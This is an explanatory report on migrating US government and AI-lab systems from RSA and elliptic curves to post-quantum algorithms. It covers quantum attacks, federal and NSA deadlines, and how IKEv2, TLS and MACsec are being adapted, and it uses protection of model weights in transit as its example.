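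## When must RSA and elliptic curves be replaced, and with what?

US civilian agencies must stop relying on RSA and elliptic curves alone in their most sensitive systems, by the end of 2030 for key establishment and by the end of 2031 for signatures. National security systems have similar deadlines but a shorter list of permitted replacements. ML-KEM replaces the older algorithms for key establishment and ML-DSA replaces them for most signatures, while AES can stay in use. None of these deadlines binds a private AI lab's training cluster, though a planned rule for federal contractors could change that.

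### What a quantum computer would break

RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring. A public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Ordinary computers have no known way to find the primes in a practical time when N is 3,072 bits long.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor N, the product of two primes, by finding a repeating pattern. The attacker picks a number a that shares no factor with N and considers the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders repeat every r steps, and r is called the period. For at least half of the choices of a, r is even and the numbers a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 each share one of the primes with N.

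For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so r = 4. Then 7² − 1 = 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 7² + 1 = 50 shares the factor 5.

For a large N, finding the period on an ordinary computer is no easier than finding the primes. A quantum computer can work on many exponents in superposition and then use interference to cancel the results that do not fit the period. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling an RSA key's length would make the attack take only about eight times as long. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) therefore rejects larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a defence.

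The same method breaks elliptic curves. An elliptic-curve public key is a point Q = kP, where P is a published point and k is the private key. The function f(x, y) = xP + yQ has the same value at (x, y) and at (x + k, y − 1), so finding its period reveals k. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against conventional computers, and a smaller quantum computer could probably break them.

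AES has no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, which searches 2ⁿ possible keys in about (π/4) × 2^(n/2) steps. For AES-128 that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, which must run one after another. A machine that completed a million steps a second would need about 460,000 years. That speed is a generous assumption, because every step includes a full AES encryption. Splitting the search among a million such machines would make it only 1,000 times faster. For AES-256, a single machine would need about 10²⁵ years.

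Governments are therefore replacing public-key methods and keeping symmetric ones. NIST will continue to approve AES-128, while the NSA requires AES-256.

### Traffic recorded today

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The recording must include the start of the connection, when the two ends exchange their public values. Shor's algorithm would recover the shared secret from those values, and the attacker could then derive the AES key that encrypts the rest of the connection. A longer AES key would not prevent this, and upgrading the system later would not protect traffic the attacker has already recorded.

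At full speed, the reference cluster's 16,384 ports carry about 819 TB a second, or 71 exabytes a day, which no eavesdropper could store for years. The model's weights take up only 2 TB and would fit on one drive. The traffic most at risk is therefore a transfer of weights between data centres or to the servers that run the model, which is also easier to tap because it leaves the building.

Stolen drives are less of a concern. SanDisk's SN650 drive protects its data keys with a PIN, so Shor's algorithm alone would not help a thief. It might help a thief who had also recorded the TLS session in which a key server sent the PIN to the drive's host.

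Signatures, unlike key establishment, are at risk only once a quantum computer exists, because an attacker cannot go back and forge the signature that authenticated a connection in 2026. An attacker with a quantum computer could, however, sign malicious firmware as if it came from the manufacturer. The later risk helps to explain why the government's deadline for signatures is a year later than for key establishment.

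But a later deadline is not a reason to delay starting. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), an NSA presentation, explains why partial migration gives much less protection for authentication than for encryption. If 99% of devices can establish keys securely, about 98% of connections are safe, because both ends must have migrated (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). If 99% have new signing credentials, an attacker can still impersonate any of the remaining 1% to every other device. In the reference cluster, that 1% would be about 164 network cards. Stern concludes that little will make the network quantum-resistant except revoking the old credentials or letting them expire.

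### How long must model weights stay secret?

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until the migration is complete, and z is the number of years until an attacker has a suitable quantum computer. If the inequality holds, the attacker will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret.

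No one knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA and elliptic curves. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, finds that most industry experts expect a code-breaking machine to be built, possibly as soon as the 2030s, and that some expect one within 10 to 20 years. The estimates vary widely, partly because no one is sure how many qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, an attack would need. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, a Google policy analyst says advances in error correction and algorithms over the past year could drastically reduce that number. Google has set a 2029 target for its own migration.

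The table assumes that a lab finishes at the end of 2030, so y is about 4. The lifetimes are also assumptions.

| How long the weights must stay secret (x) | x + y | Quantum computer in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, until newer models overtake the model | 6 | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| 5 years, if its capabilities remain rare | 9 | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| 15 years, if the weights reveal lasting secrets | 19 | Exposed | Exposed | Safe |

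The three exposed results in the five-year column differ in seriousness. With a two-year lifetime, only transfers made in the final year of the migration would still matter when the attacker could read them, whereas with a five-year lifetime every transfer from now on would. The lab could avoid the exposure in the two-year case by upgrading its weight-carrying links within a year and the rest of its systems later.

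If x, the number of years data must stay secret, is greater than z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break its encryption, no migration is fast enough to protect data that has already been recorded. For example, if a model's weights must stay secret for 15 years and a quantum computer is 10 years away, anyone who has recorded the encrypted weights could decrypt them before the 15 years are up. Migrating would still protect the weights of later models.

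For most models, a lifetime of two to five years seems more realistic than 15. A 2026 model decrypted in 2036 would probably be far behind the models of the day. The longer lifetime is reasonable for a model trained on classified documents or medical records, because it may have memorised passages that remain sensitive after its capabilities are out of date. Ciphertext recorded now and decrypted later is therefore less of a threat to ordinary weights than to diplomatic cables. Weights would still be a convenient target for the owner of an early, scarce quantum computer, because breaking one key exchange might decrypt an entire 2 TB transfer.

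A lab also controls both ends of a link between its own data centres, so unlike a public website, it can install a shared symmetric key at each end in advance and avoid using public-key methods for secrecy. The NSA considers such keys a better short-term answer than unvalidated post-quantum software. The civilian guidance appears to disagree. Vought (2026), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), advises agencies in a single sentence, without explanation, to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols". The most likely concern is the difficulty of distributing such keys across a large agency, since a ban on symmetric encryption would make no sense. Distributing them for a few links between sites is much easier.

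### The replacement algorithms

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. One of them, FIPS 203, specifies ML-KEM, a key encapsulation mechanism. One machine generates a key pair and sends the public key to the other. The second machine uses that key to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy of it, then sends back the encrypted copy. The first machine decrypts the copy with its private key, and both machines derive their AES keys from the secret.

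ML-KEM relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, the public key consists of a matrix A and a vector t = As + e, where s is the secret and e is a set of small random errors. Anyone could find s with school algebra if there were no errors, but with the errors there is no known efficient method for either classical or quantum computers. Nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist, so NIST wants alternatives based on different mathematics.

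FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that also relies on lattices. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. It is the more conservative design, but it signs slowly and its signatures are about 8 to 50 KB.

More standards are on the way:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FN-DSA, also called Falcon (planned as FIPS 206) | Smaller lattice signatures | OMB still treated it as a future option in June 2026 |
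| HQC | Backup to ML-KEM, built on error-correcting codes | NIST selected it in March 2025; OMB treated it as a future option in June 2026 |
| Further SLH-DSA parameter sets (SP 800-230) | Keys that sign only a limited number of times | Draft of April 2026 |
| Nine other signature schemes | Alternatives to the existing signatures | In a third round of evaluation since May 2026 |

NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list gives the draft's date, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* gives the number of candidates. A buyer has no reason to wait for any of them, because the finished standards already cover key establishment and signatures.

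The new algorithms produce larger signatures. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, lists 384 bytes for RSA-3072, 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA and about 4,600 bytes for the largest. The OMB memorandum's figure of 1–2 KB is therefore too low even for the smallest version. The larger signatures would hardly affect an AI cluster's bandwidth. If all 16,384 network cards authenticated at once with the largest version, their signatures would total about 75 MB. Signature size causes more trouble in protocols that limit the length of their opening messages and in chips with little memory.

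### NIST's retirement schedule

On 27 October 2026, NIST published its final schedule for retiring the old public-key algorithms in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which lists the standards that a quantum computer would break and their replacements. NIST will deprecate the old algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. An organisation may keep using a deprecated algorithm if it assesses and accepts the risk. Once NIST disallows an algorithm, nobody following NIST's standards may use it to protect data (MeriTalk, *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*).

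The final schedule is stricter than the November 2024 draft. A copy of the draft's signature table kept by NAESB, an energy industry standards body, shows that NIST had planned to deprecate only keys with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, in 2030. Stronger keys, including RSA-3072 and those on the common P-256 elliptic curve, would have remained fully acceptable until 2035. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final version deprecates every approved key size after 2030. The stricter schedule is more logical because the extra length of RSA-3072 helps against ordinary computers but hardly delays Shor's algorithm.

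System owners should not wait until 2035 to replace RSA and elliptic curves. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST intends the years between 2030 and 2035 for lower-risk systems that are hard to upgrade. Earlier algorithm changes took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. Even 10 years, counted from August 2024, would end in 2034.

### The executive order of 22 June 2026

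The earlier deadlines for sensitive civilian systems come from Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), introduced in the first section. The White House first numbered the order 14409, and early coverage may still use that number.

The order requires high-value assets and high-impact systems to use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. A high-value asset is information or a system that the government has designated as especially important under an OMB policy. A high-impact system is one where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause the most serious of three levels of harm. The order excludes national security systems from these deadlines, but the NSA must report to the President every year on those systems' progress.

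OMB had 90 days to issue guidance and took two. Vought's memorandum of 24 June extends the deadlines to any other system that holds highly sensitive data or is particularly vulnerable to a quantum attack. Agencies should include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, and those that control access with the old public-key algorithms. The memorandum divides the work into phases:

- inventory and planning in 2026 and 2027
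- pilots and early migrations in 2027 and 2028
- key establishment on priority systems from 2028 to 2030
- signatures on those systems in 2031
- all remaining systems by 2035

By 2 January 2030, a date set in an earlier order, agencies must also support TLS 1.3, the version of the protocol that post-quantum key establishment builds on.

Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans that followed IR 8547, but NIST published the final version five days after that deadline. An agency that relied on the draft may have planned to keep RSA-3072 on ordinary systems until 2035 without formally accepting the risk. If so, it would now have to revise its plan.

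Agencies were also poorly prepared. None of the 24 that GAO examined had fully carried out the preparatory steps it looked for, such as inventorying their cryptography and estimating the cost of replacing it. GAO's October 2026 report is the public version of a sensitive one from September 2025, so the findings probably describe agencies before the order.

Certification could be another obstacle. NVIDIA's H100 received its FIPS 140-3 certificate 52 months after NVIDIA announced the chip. A chip announced in December 2026 that took as long would be certified in April 2031, after the deadline for key establishment. The order gives NIST until 19 December 2026 to revise the module validation programme so that it issues certificates faster. That will help only if vendors also start testing earlier.

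The proposed rule for contractors is also due on 19 December and does not seem to have appeared by late November. The council that writes federal purchasing rules released four proposals on 18 September. But National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) describes them as part of a general overhaul, and they leave out the parts of the regulation on information technology and information security.

The order sets a deadline only for proposing the contractor requirement, which has no legal force until the council has considered public comments and issued a final rule. Some press accounts make the requirement sound more settled. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, reported that agencies must issue a regulation requiring contractors to comply by the end of 2030. A second proposal, due by 19 March 2027, would require contractors to accept outside reports of missing encryption or unapproved algorithms.

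### The NSA's algorithms and dates

For national security systems, the NSA chose a smaller set of algorithms, called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The NSA normally permits only the strongest version of each algorithm and applies the same parameters at every level of classification.

| Algorithm | Function | Standard | Required version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encryption of data | FIPS 197 | 256-bit keys |
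| ML-KEM | Key establishment | FIPS 203 | ML-KEM-1024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures of every kind | FIPS 204 | ML-DSA-87 |
| SHA-2 | Hashing | FIPS 180-4 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
| LMS or XMSS | Signatures on firmware and software only | SP 800-208 | Any approved parameters; the NSA recommends LMS with SHA-256/192 |
| SHA-3 | Integrity checks inside hardware only, such as at start-up | FIPS 202 | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 |

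A product can therefore meet NIST's standards but not the NSA's. Vought's example of a post-quantum TLS connection uses ML-KEM-768, which FIPS 203 allows but CNSA 2.0 does not. SLH-DSA is a NIST standard, but the NSA does not approve it for any use on national security systems. SanDisk's drive may also fall short, because CNSA 2.0 requires 256-bit AES keys and it is unclear whether the drive encrypts user data with 128-bit or 256-bit keys.

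LMS and XMSS are hash-based signature schemes in which each private key contains a fixed supply of one-time keys. The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, because the two signatures together could allow an attacker to forge a third. Restoring a signing server from an old backup could cause this mistake, so the NSA advises vendors to sign inside dedicated hardware that tracks which keys have been used. A network card that only checks signatures doesn't carry this risk, and its implementation needs only an algorithm certificate.

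The NSA accepts this inconvenience because firmware is urgent. In many chips, the code that checks the first firmware signature is built into the hardware and cannot be updated. If a lab bought 16,384 network cards in 2027 that could check only RSA signatures at start-up, it might have to replace every card to make start-up quantum-resistant. A lab can avoid this by asking, before it buys, which signatures the cards can check at start-up, even if it plans to turn on post-quantum key establishment much later.

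The dates for CNSA 2.0 come from several documents and look inconsistent at first. The NSA's September 2022 announcement of the suite set dates by type of product. Networking equipment, such as routers and VPN gateways, was to support and prefer the new algorithms by 2026 and use them exclusively by 2030. "Prefer" means that a device uses the new algorithms whenever the other end supports them. Operating systems and web browsers had until 2033 to use them exclusively.

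The Committee on National Security Systems has since put general dates into its Policy 15. The NSA's account of the policy gives three:

- From 1 January 2027, new acquisitions must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support it.
- By 31 December 2031, they must use its algorithms.

Each date applies "unless otherwise noted". Stern's March 2026 slides give a shorter version of the same sequence, with all equipment capable of quantum resistance by 2030 and all systems quantum-resistant by 2031.

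The dates are consistent because the 2027 date covers what an agency buys, the 2030 date in Policy 15 covers which algorithms its equipment can use, and the 2031 date covers which algorithms the equipment actually uses. Under the policy alone, an encryptor that supports the new algorithms could still fall back to elliptic curves during 2031 when connecting to older equipment. The 2022 schedule would end this fallback a year earlier for networking equipment.

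Stern notes that particular product lines may have their own timelines, so the stricter date could still apply. The NSA separately expects to finish transitioning equipment already in service by the end of 2030. An owner of network equipment should therefore plan for 2030. The 2033 dates for browsers and operating systems are harder to rely on, because the general rule is now 2031.

IKEv2 is an exception to the "exclusively" requirement. The NSA expects the protocol to keep an elliptic-curve or similar exchange alongside ML-KEM-1024 for the foreseeable future, because ML-KEM's larger public key does not fit easily into IKEv2's first messages.

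The 2027 date will probably have many exceptions at first. Agencies must buy evaluated products, and Stern said in March that the NSA would finish rewriting its protection profiles only by the end of 2026. Some of the new profiles will require quantum resistance only for a product's update mechanism. The NSA also lets systems with an existing valid evaluation keep their approval until that evaluation expires. Agencies have less freedom to grant their own exceptions, because their authorising officials must report departures from the suite to the NSA, and the updated Policy 15 cancelled the waivers of the previous eight years.

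### The dates by regime

The table combines the main deadlines. The executive order binds agencies as an instruction from the President, but it depends on available funding and gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. IR 8547 is a report rather than a mandatory standard, and agencies must follow it mainly because OMB instructs them to.

| Date | Regime | Systems | Requirement | Legal force |
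|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | NSA schedule of 2022 | Networking equipment on national security systems | Support and prefer CNSA 2.0 | NSA guidance |
| 1 January 2027 | CNSS Policy 15 | New purchases for national security systems | Comply with CNSA 2.0 | Binding on agencies, with exceptions |
| 2 January 2030 | Executive Order 14306 and OMB | Civilian agency systems | Support TLS 1.3 or its successor | Binding on agencies |
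| 31 December 2030 | Executive Order 14412 and OMB | High-value, high-impact and other sensitive civilian systems | Post-quantum key establishment | Binding on agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Planned purchasing rule | "Covered contractors", not yet defined | Comply with NIST's FIPS, including the post-quantum standards | None until there is a final rule |
| 31 December 2030 | CNSS Policy 15 | Equipment and services on national security systems | Phase out whatever cannot support CNSA 2.0 | Binding on agencies, with exceptions |
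| 2030 | NSA schedule of 2022 | Networking equipment on national security systems | Use CNSA 2.0 exclusively | NSA guidance |
| After 2030 | NIST IR 8547 | Systems that follow NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated | Owner must accept the risk |
| 31 December 2031 | Executive Order 14412 and OMB | High-value, high-impact and other sensitive civilian systems | Post-quantum signatures | Binding on agencies |
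| 31 December 2031 | CNSS Policy 15 | All national security systems | Use CNSA 2.0 | Binding on agencies, with exceptions |
| 2035 | National Security Memorandum 10 and OMB | Remaining federal systems | Complete the migration | Government-wide target |
| After 2035 | NIST IR 8547 | Systems that follow NIST standards | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed | Mandatory for agencies through NIST's standards; voluntary for private firms unless a contract requires it |

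## How are IKEv2, MACsec and TLS being made resistant to quantum attack?

IKEv2 and TLS use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to prove who is at each end. Engineers are adding ML-KEM for key agreement, often alongside an elliptic-curve exchange, and replacing the old signatures with ML-DSA. MACsec needs no public-key cryptography if an operator installs its keys in advance.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IKEv2 and TLS, publishes finished specifications as numbered documents called RFCs. Unfinished specifications are Internet-Drafts, which can change and which expire after six months. Several of the specifications that a CNSA 2.0 product needs are still drafts.

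### IKEv2

An IKEv2 connection begins with an exchange called IKE_SA_INIT. The two ends send each other their lists of algorithms, random numbers and the public values of a Diffie-Hellman exchange, usually on an elliptic curve. Each end combines its own private value with the other's public one, which gives both the same secret. None of these messages is encrypted, because the two ends have no key yet.

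The two ends use the Diffie-Hellman secret to derive keys that encrypt the next exchange, IKE_AUTH, in which each end sends a certificate and a signature that covers its earlier messages. They then derive the AES keys for the IPsec traffic and replace those keys from time to time. The Diffie-Hellman exchange is the part that a "harvest now, decrypt later" attacker would break.

The oldest remedy is a pre-shared key. Under RFC 8784, published in June 2020, both ends hold a secret that never crosses the network. IKEv2 derives its traffic keys from an internal value, SK_d, and RFC 8784 changes how the two ends calculate it:

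SK_d = prf+(PPK, SK_d′)

PPK is the pre-shared key, SK_d′ is the value that IKEv2 would otherwise use, and prf+ is a keyed function that produces as many pseudorandom bits as the protocol needs. An attacker who breaks the Diffie-Hellman exchange learns SK_d′ but cannot compute the value that replaces it without the PPK.

This protects the traffic but not the IKE_AUTH messages, so the attacker could still read both ends' identities and settings. The IETF (2025) has since published RFC 9867, which mixes in the pre-shared key before IKE_AUTH begins.

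Operators who don't want to distribute pre-shared keys need ML-KEM, whose messages are much larger than those of elliptic-curve key exchange. *Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Kampanakis, 2026) gives the sizes, which the table compares with the 1,500-byte limit of an ordinary Ethernet packet.

| Method | Initiator sends | Responder sends | Fits in one packet of IKE_SA_INIT? |
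|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 elliptic curve | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Yes |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | Yes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | Not on every network |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | No |

A packet carrying an ML-KEM-1024 public key is at least 1,632 bytes long with headers, not counting the list of algorithms and the random number. IKEv2 can split long messages, but it encrypts and authenticates each fragment separately, and the keys for this do not exist during IKE_SA_INIT. The Internet Protocol would have to split the packet instead. Many firewalls discard packets split this way, and the connection would then fail.

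The solution is to start with a small exchange and use its keys to protect a large one. RFC 9242, from May 2022, adds a step called IKE_INTERMEDIATE between IKE_SA_INIT and IKE_AUTH. RFC 9370, from May 2023, lets the two ends perform up to seven additional key exchanges. Kampanakis describes how ML-KEM uses them:

1. The two ends complete an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive a temporary set of keys.
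2. The initiator sends an ML-KEM public key in IKE_INTERMEDIATE, encrypted under the temporary keys and split into fragments if necessary.
3. The responder sends back the ML-KEM ciphertext in the same way, and both ends now share a 32-byte secret.
4. Both ends mix this secret into their existing keys and continue to IKE_AUTH.

An attacker with a quantum computer could break the first step and read the ML-KEM public key and ciphertext. But as long as ML-KEM is secure, these do not reveal the 32-byte secret, so the final keys stay safe.

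*Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for IPsec* (Guthrie and Jenkins, 2026), a draft set of NSA rules for using the protocol, applies this design to national security systems. It permits the P-384 curve or an older Diffie-Hellman group of 3,072 or 4,096 bits for the opening exchange. Exactly one further exchange must follow, using ML-KEM-1024. The NSA could have put ML-KEM-512 in the opening message, but Guthrie and Jenkins prefer the older methods because existing equipment already supports them.

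An AI cluster often uses "jumbo" packets of about 9,000 bytes, large enough to hold an ML-KEM-1024 key. Kampanakis allows any version of ML-KEM in the opening message if the network can guarantee enough space. The NSA's draft has no such exception, so a compliant device would have to perform the elliptic-curve exchange even on a network whose packets could hold the ML-KEM key.

An attacker who could break elliptic curves within seconds might also tamper with a live negotiation so that both ends skip ML-KEM. The simplest defence Kampanakis gives is to disable every option that uses only the old algorithms. The attack does not work on recordings, but an operator who adds ML-KEM and leaves the old options enabled is still vulnerable to it.

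### TLS 1.3

A TLS 1.3 client opens with a message containing a public value called a key share. The server replies with its own key share, and both ends derive encryption keys. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the conversation so far. The client may also have to present a certificate, which is common between machines within one company.

ML-KEM fits easily into the TLS key exchange, with an ML-KEM public key as the client's key share and the ciphertext as the server's. TLS normally runs over TCP, which divides long messages into packets and reassembles them, so TLS needs no equivalent of IKE_INTERMEDIATE. Some old firewalls and servers fail when the client's first message spans more than one packet, but a company that controls both ends of the connection can test for that.

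The IETF has defined two kinds of post-quantum key exchange for TLS 1.3. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) specifies three hybrids, each of which combines ML-KEM with elliptic-curve key exchange. The client sends both public values together, and the client and server each join the two resulting secrets before deriving keys. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies ML-KEM alone.

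| Key exchange | Client's key share | Server's key share | Compliant with the NSA's draft TLS profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes | No |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,249 bytes | 1,153 bytes | No |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes | No |
| ML-KEM-1024 alone | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | Yes |

The last column comes from *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for TLS 1.3* (Becker and Jenkins, 2026). A compliant connection must use ML-KEM-1024 alone, ML-DSA-87 signatures and AES-256 in GCM mode. SecP384r1MLKEM1024 does not comply, even though it contains ML-KEM-1024. The draft permits a pre-shared key only alongside certificates, except when the two ends resume an earlier session. It also forbids "early data", which a client sends before the handshake is complete, because an attacker could record and resend it.

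Certificates need new formats as well as new signatures. RFC 9881 defined the format for ML-DSA in October 2025, and RFC 9935 did the same for ML-KEM in March 2026. *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, 2026) requires an ML-DSA-87 signature on every certificate and every list of revoked certificates. To comply, a company must therefore replace both its servers' certificates and the authority that issues them.

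### How many bytes does a handshake add?

The table counts the keys and signatures in one TLS handshake in which both ends present a certificate. It assumes that each certificate comes directly from an authority the other end already trusts.

| Item | Size | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 public key | 1,568 bytes | 1 | 1,568 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext | 1,568 bytes | 1 | 1,568 bytes |
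| ML-DSA-87 public key, inside a certificate | 2,592 bytes | 2 | 5,184 bytes |
| Issuer's ML-DSA-87 signature on a certificate | 4,627 bytes | 2 | 9,254 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 signature on the handshake | 4,627 bytes | 2 | 9,254 bytes |
| Total | | | 26,828 bytes |

The same handshake with P-384 alone would need about 800 bytes. IKEv2 under the NSA's draft needs 192 bytes more than the table shows, because it does an elliptic-curve exchange first. Names, dates and packet headers add a little to all these figures.

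Even after the 33-fold increase, the handshake adds little traffic. A 400 Gb/s port in the reference cluster sends the 26,828 bytes in about half a microsecond. Copying the model's 2 TB of weights over the same link would move about 75 million times as much data. Repeating the full handshake every hour would use less than one part in six billion of the port's capacity.

The number of round trips matters more than the number of bytes. A TCP sender typically sends ten packets, or about 14,600 bytes, before waiting for an acknowledgement. The server's key share, certificate and signature total 13,414 bytes, which just fits. If the server also has to send an intermediate authority's certificate, the total rises to 20,633 bytes and the handshake needs another round trip. The extra delay could be noticeable on a website with many short visits, but it doesn't matter for a link between data centres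 that stays open for hours.

### MACsec

MACsec gets its keys from a companion protocol, MACsec Key Agreement (MKA). The IEEE, which publishes the Ethernet standards, defines it in 802.1X. MKA starts from a long-term secret shared by the two ends of the link, the connectivity association key (CAK), and then works as follows:

1. Each end uses an AES-based function to derive two keys from the CAK, one for encrypting other keys and one for authenticating MKA's messages.
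2. The two ends elect one of themselves, often the switch, as key server.
3. The key server generates a session key, encrypts it with the key-encrypting key and sends it to the other end.
4. Both ends encrypt frames with the session key until the frame counter is nearly used up, when the key server sends a new one.

Every step uses symmetric cryptography, which Shor's algorithm doesn't break. If the CAK is 256 random bits, the link's secrecy and authentication already resist quantum attack. The length matters because the key-encrypting key is only as long as the CAK, and a 256-bit session key encrypted under a 128-bit key would not meet the NSA's requirement for AES-256.

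The CAK must also be random. If an administrator types in a memorable phrase, an attacker can record a single MKA message, try phrases on an ordinary computer and check each one against the message's authentication tag.

This protection disappears if the CAK comes from a certificate-based handshake. Many organisations use EAP-TLS, in which the device at one end of the link performs a TLS handshake with a central authentication server, and the switch relays the messages. The device and the server each derive a master key from the handshake, the server sends a copy to the switch, and the device and switch calculate the CAK from it. If the handshake used elliptic-curve key exchange, an attacker who had recorded it could later use a quantum computer to recover the master key, and from that the CAK, every session key and the traffic.

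When MACsec gets its keys through EAP-TLS, using ML-KEM in the TLS handshake makes that handshake resistant to quantum attack. The operator must also protect the connection over which the authentication server sends the master key to the switch, since an attacker who recorded that connection could get the key from it without breaking the handshake.

Large certificates cause more trouble in EAP-TLS than in ordinary TLS, because EAP-TLS splits messages into fragments of around 1,000 bytes and waits for a reply to each one. The handshake in the table would take about 28 round trips, or about 43 with one intermediate certificate at each end. Many switches abandon a session that has not finished after 40 to 50 round trips. Operators should therefore either test post-quantum certificates on their own switches before relying on them or keep the certificate chain short.

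Pre-shared keys avoid these problems, but somebody has to manage them. If each of the reference cluster's 16,384 ports had its own CAK, each key change would require 32,768 installations, one at each end of every link. Using one CAK everywhere would reduce the work, but a single compromised network card would then expose the whole fabric. IPsec between every pair of ports would take far more work, because there are about 134 million pairs.

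Automation makes 16,384 keys manageable, but if the management server distributes them over TLS with elliptic curves, it reintroduces the quantum vulnerability they were meant to remove. A fixed CAK also lacks forward secrecy, so anyone who steals it can decrypt session keys recorded earlier. IKEv2 with a pre-shared key is more secure against such theft, because an attacker with the stolen key must also break the Diffie-Hellman exchange.

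The NSA says such keys are so complex to manage that they are generally restricted to specialised uses. Links between a lab's data centres are few enough to qualify. For the 16,384 links inside the cluster, post-quantum EAP-TLS would probably be easier to run once switches and network cards support it.

### Which specifications are finished?

The table gives the latest known status of each document in late 2026.

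| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8784 | Pre-shared keys in IKEv2 | RFC, June 2020 |
| RFC 9242 | IKE_INTERMEDIATE | RFC, May 2022 |
| RFC 9370 | Several key exchanges in IKEv2 | RFC, May 2023 |
| RFC 9867 | Earlier mixing of pre-shared keys in IKEv2 | RFC, November 2025 |
| Kampanakis | ML-KEM in IKEv2 | Draft; approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 |
| IKEv2 signature authentication using PQC | ML-DSA in IKEv2 | Draft, July 2026 |
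| RFC 9881 and RFC 9935 | ML-DSA and ML-KEM in certificates | RFCs, October 2025 and March 2026 |
| RFC 10024 (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) | Hybrid key exchange in TLS | RFC, August 2026 |
| Connolly | ML-KEM alone in TLS | Draft; approved and awaiting publication in September 2026 |
| Guthrie and Jenkins | NSA profile for IPsec | Draft, July 2026 |
| Becker and Jenkins | NSA profile for TLS | Draft, July 2026; under IESG review in October |
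| Jenkins | NSA profile for certificates | Draft, July 2026 |

None of the three NSA profiles will be an IETF standard, and each states that it does not have IETF consensus. The TLS profile is an independent submission. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, checks such submissions only for conflicts with the IETF's own work.

The current drafts expire on 6 and 20 January 2027, days after new purchases for national security systems must begin complying with CNSA 2.0. Vendors may therefore have to build to a draft. The risk is modest because the algorithms are settled, but a late change to a protocol detail could still stop two products from connecting.

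### Hybrids or ML-KEM alone?

The draft for ML-KEM alone in TLS went through three rounds of final comments in its working group and survived several appeals, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026). The IESG (2026) then asked the whole IETF for comments by 13 August. The draft will become an informational RFC, whereas the hybrids' RFC is on the standards track. When the IESG approved the hybrids, it reported that the working group could not agree on which ones to mark as recommended.

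Hybrids are meant to protect data if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM. Cryptographers have studied elliptic curves for longer, and new algorithms have failed before. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its French counterpart, ANSSI, have recommended hybrids for this reason. They also worry about mistakes in new code, such as running times that vary with the secret key. An attacker has to defeat both methods in a hybrid, so a product that adds ML-KEM should be no weaker than the one it replaces.

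The NSA has confidence in ML-KEM and does not require hybrids for security. It argues that products fail more often because of faulty code or configuration than because someone breaks the algorithm, and that a hybrid adds code. With a hybrid, both ends must support the same pair of algorithms and the same way of combining them, and users would have to migrate twice, first to the hybrid and later to ML-KEM alone.

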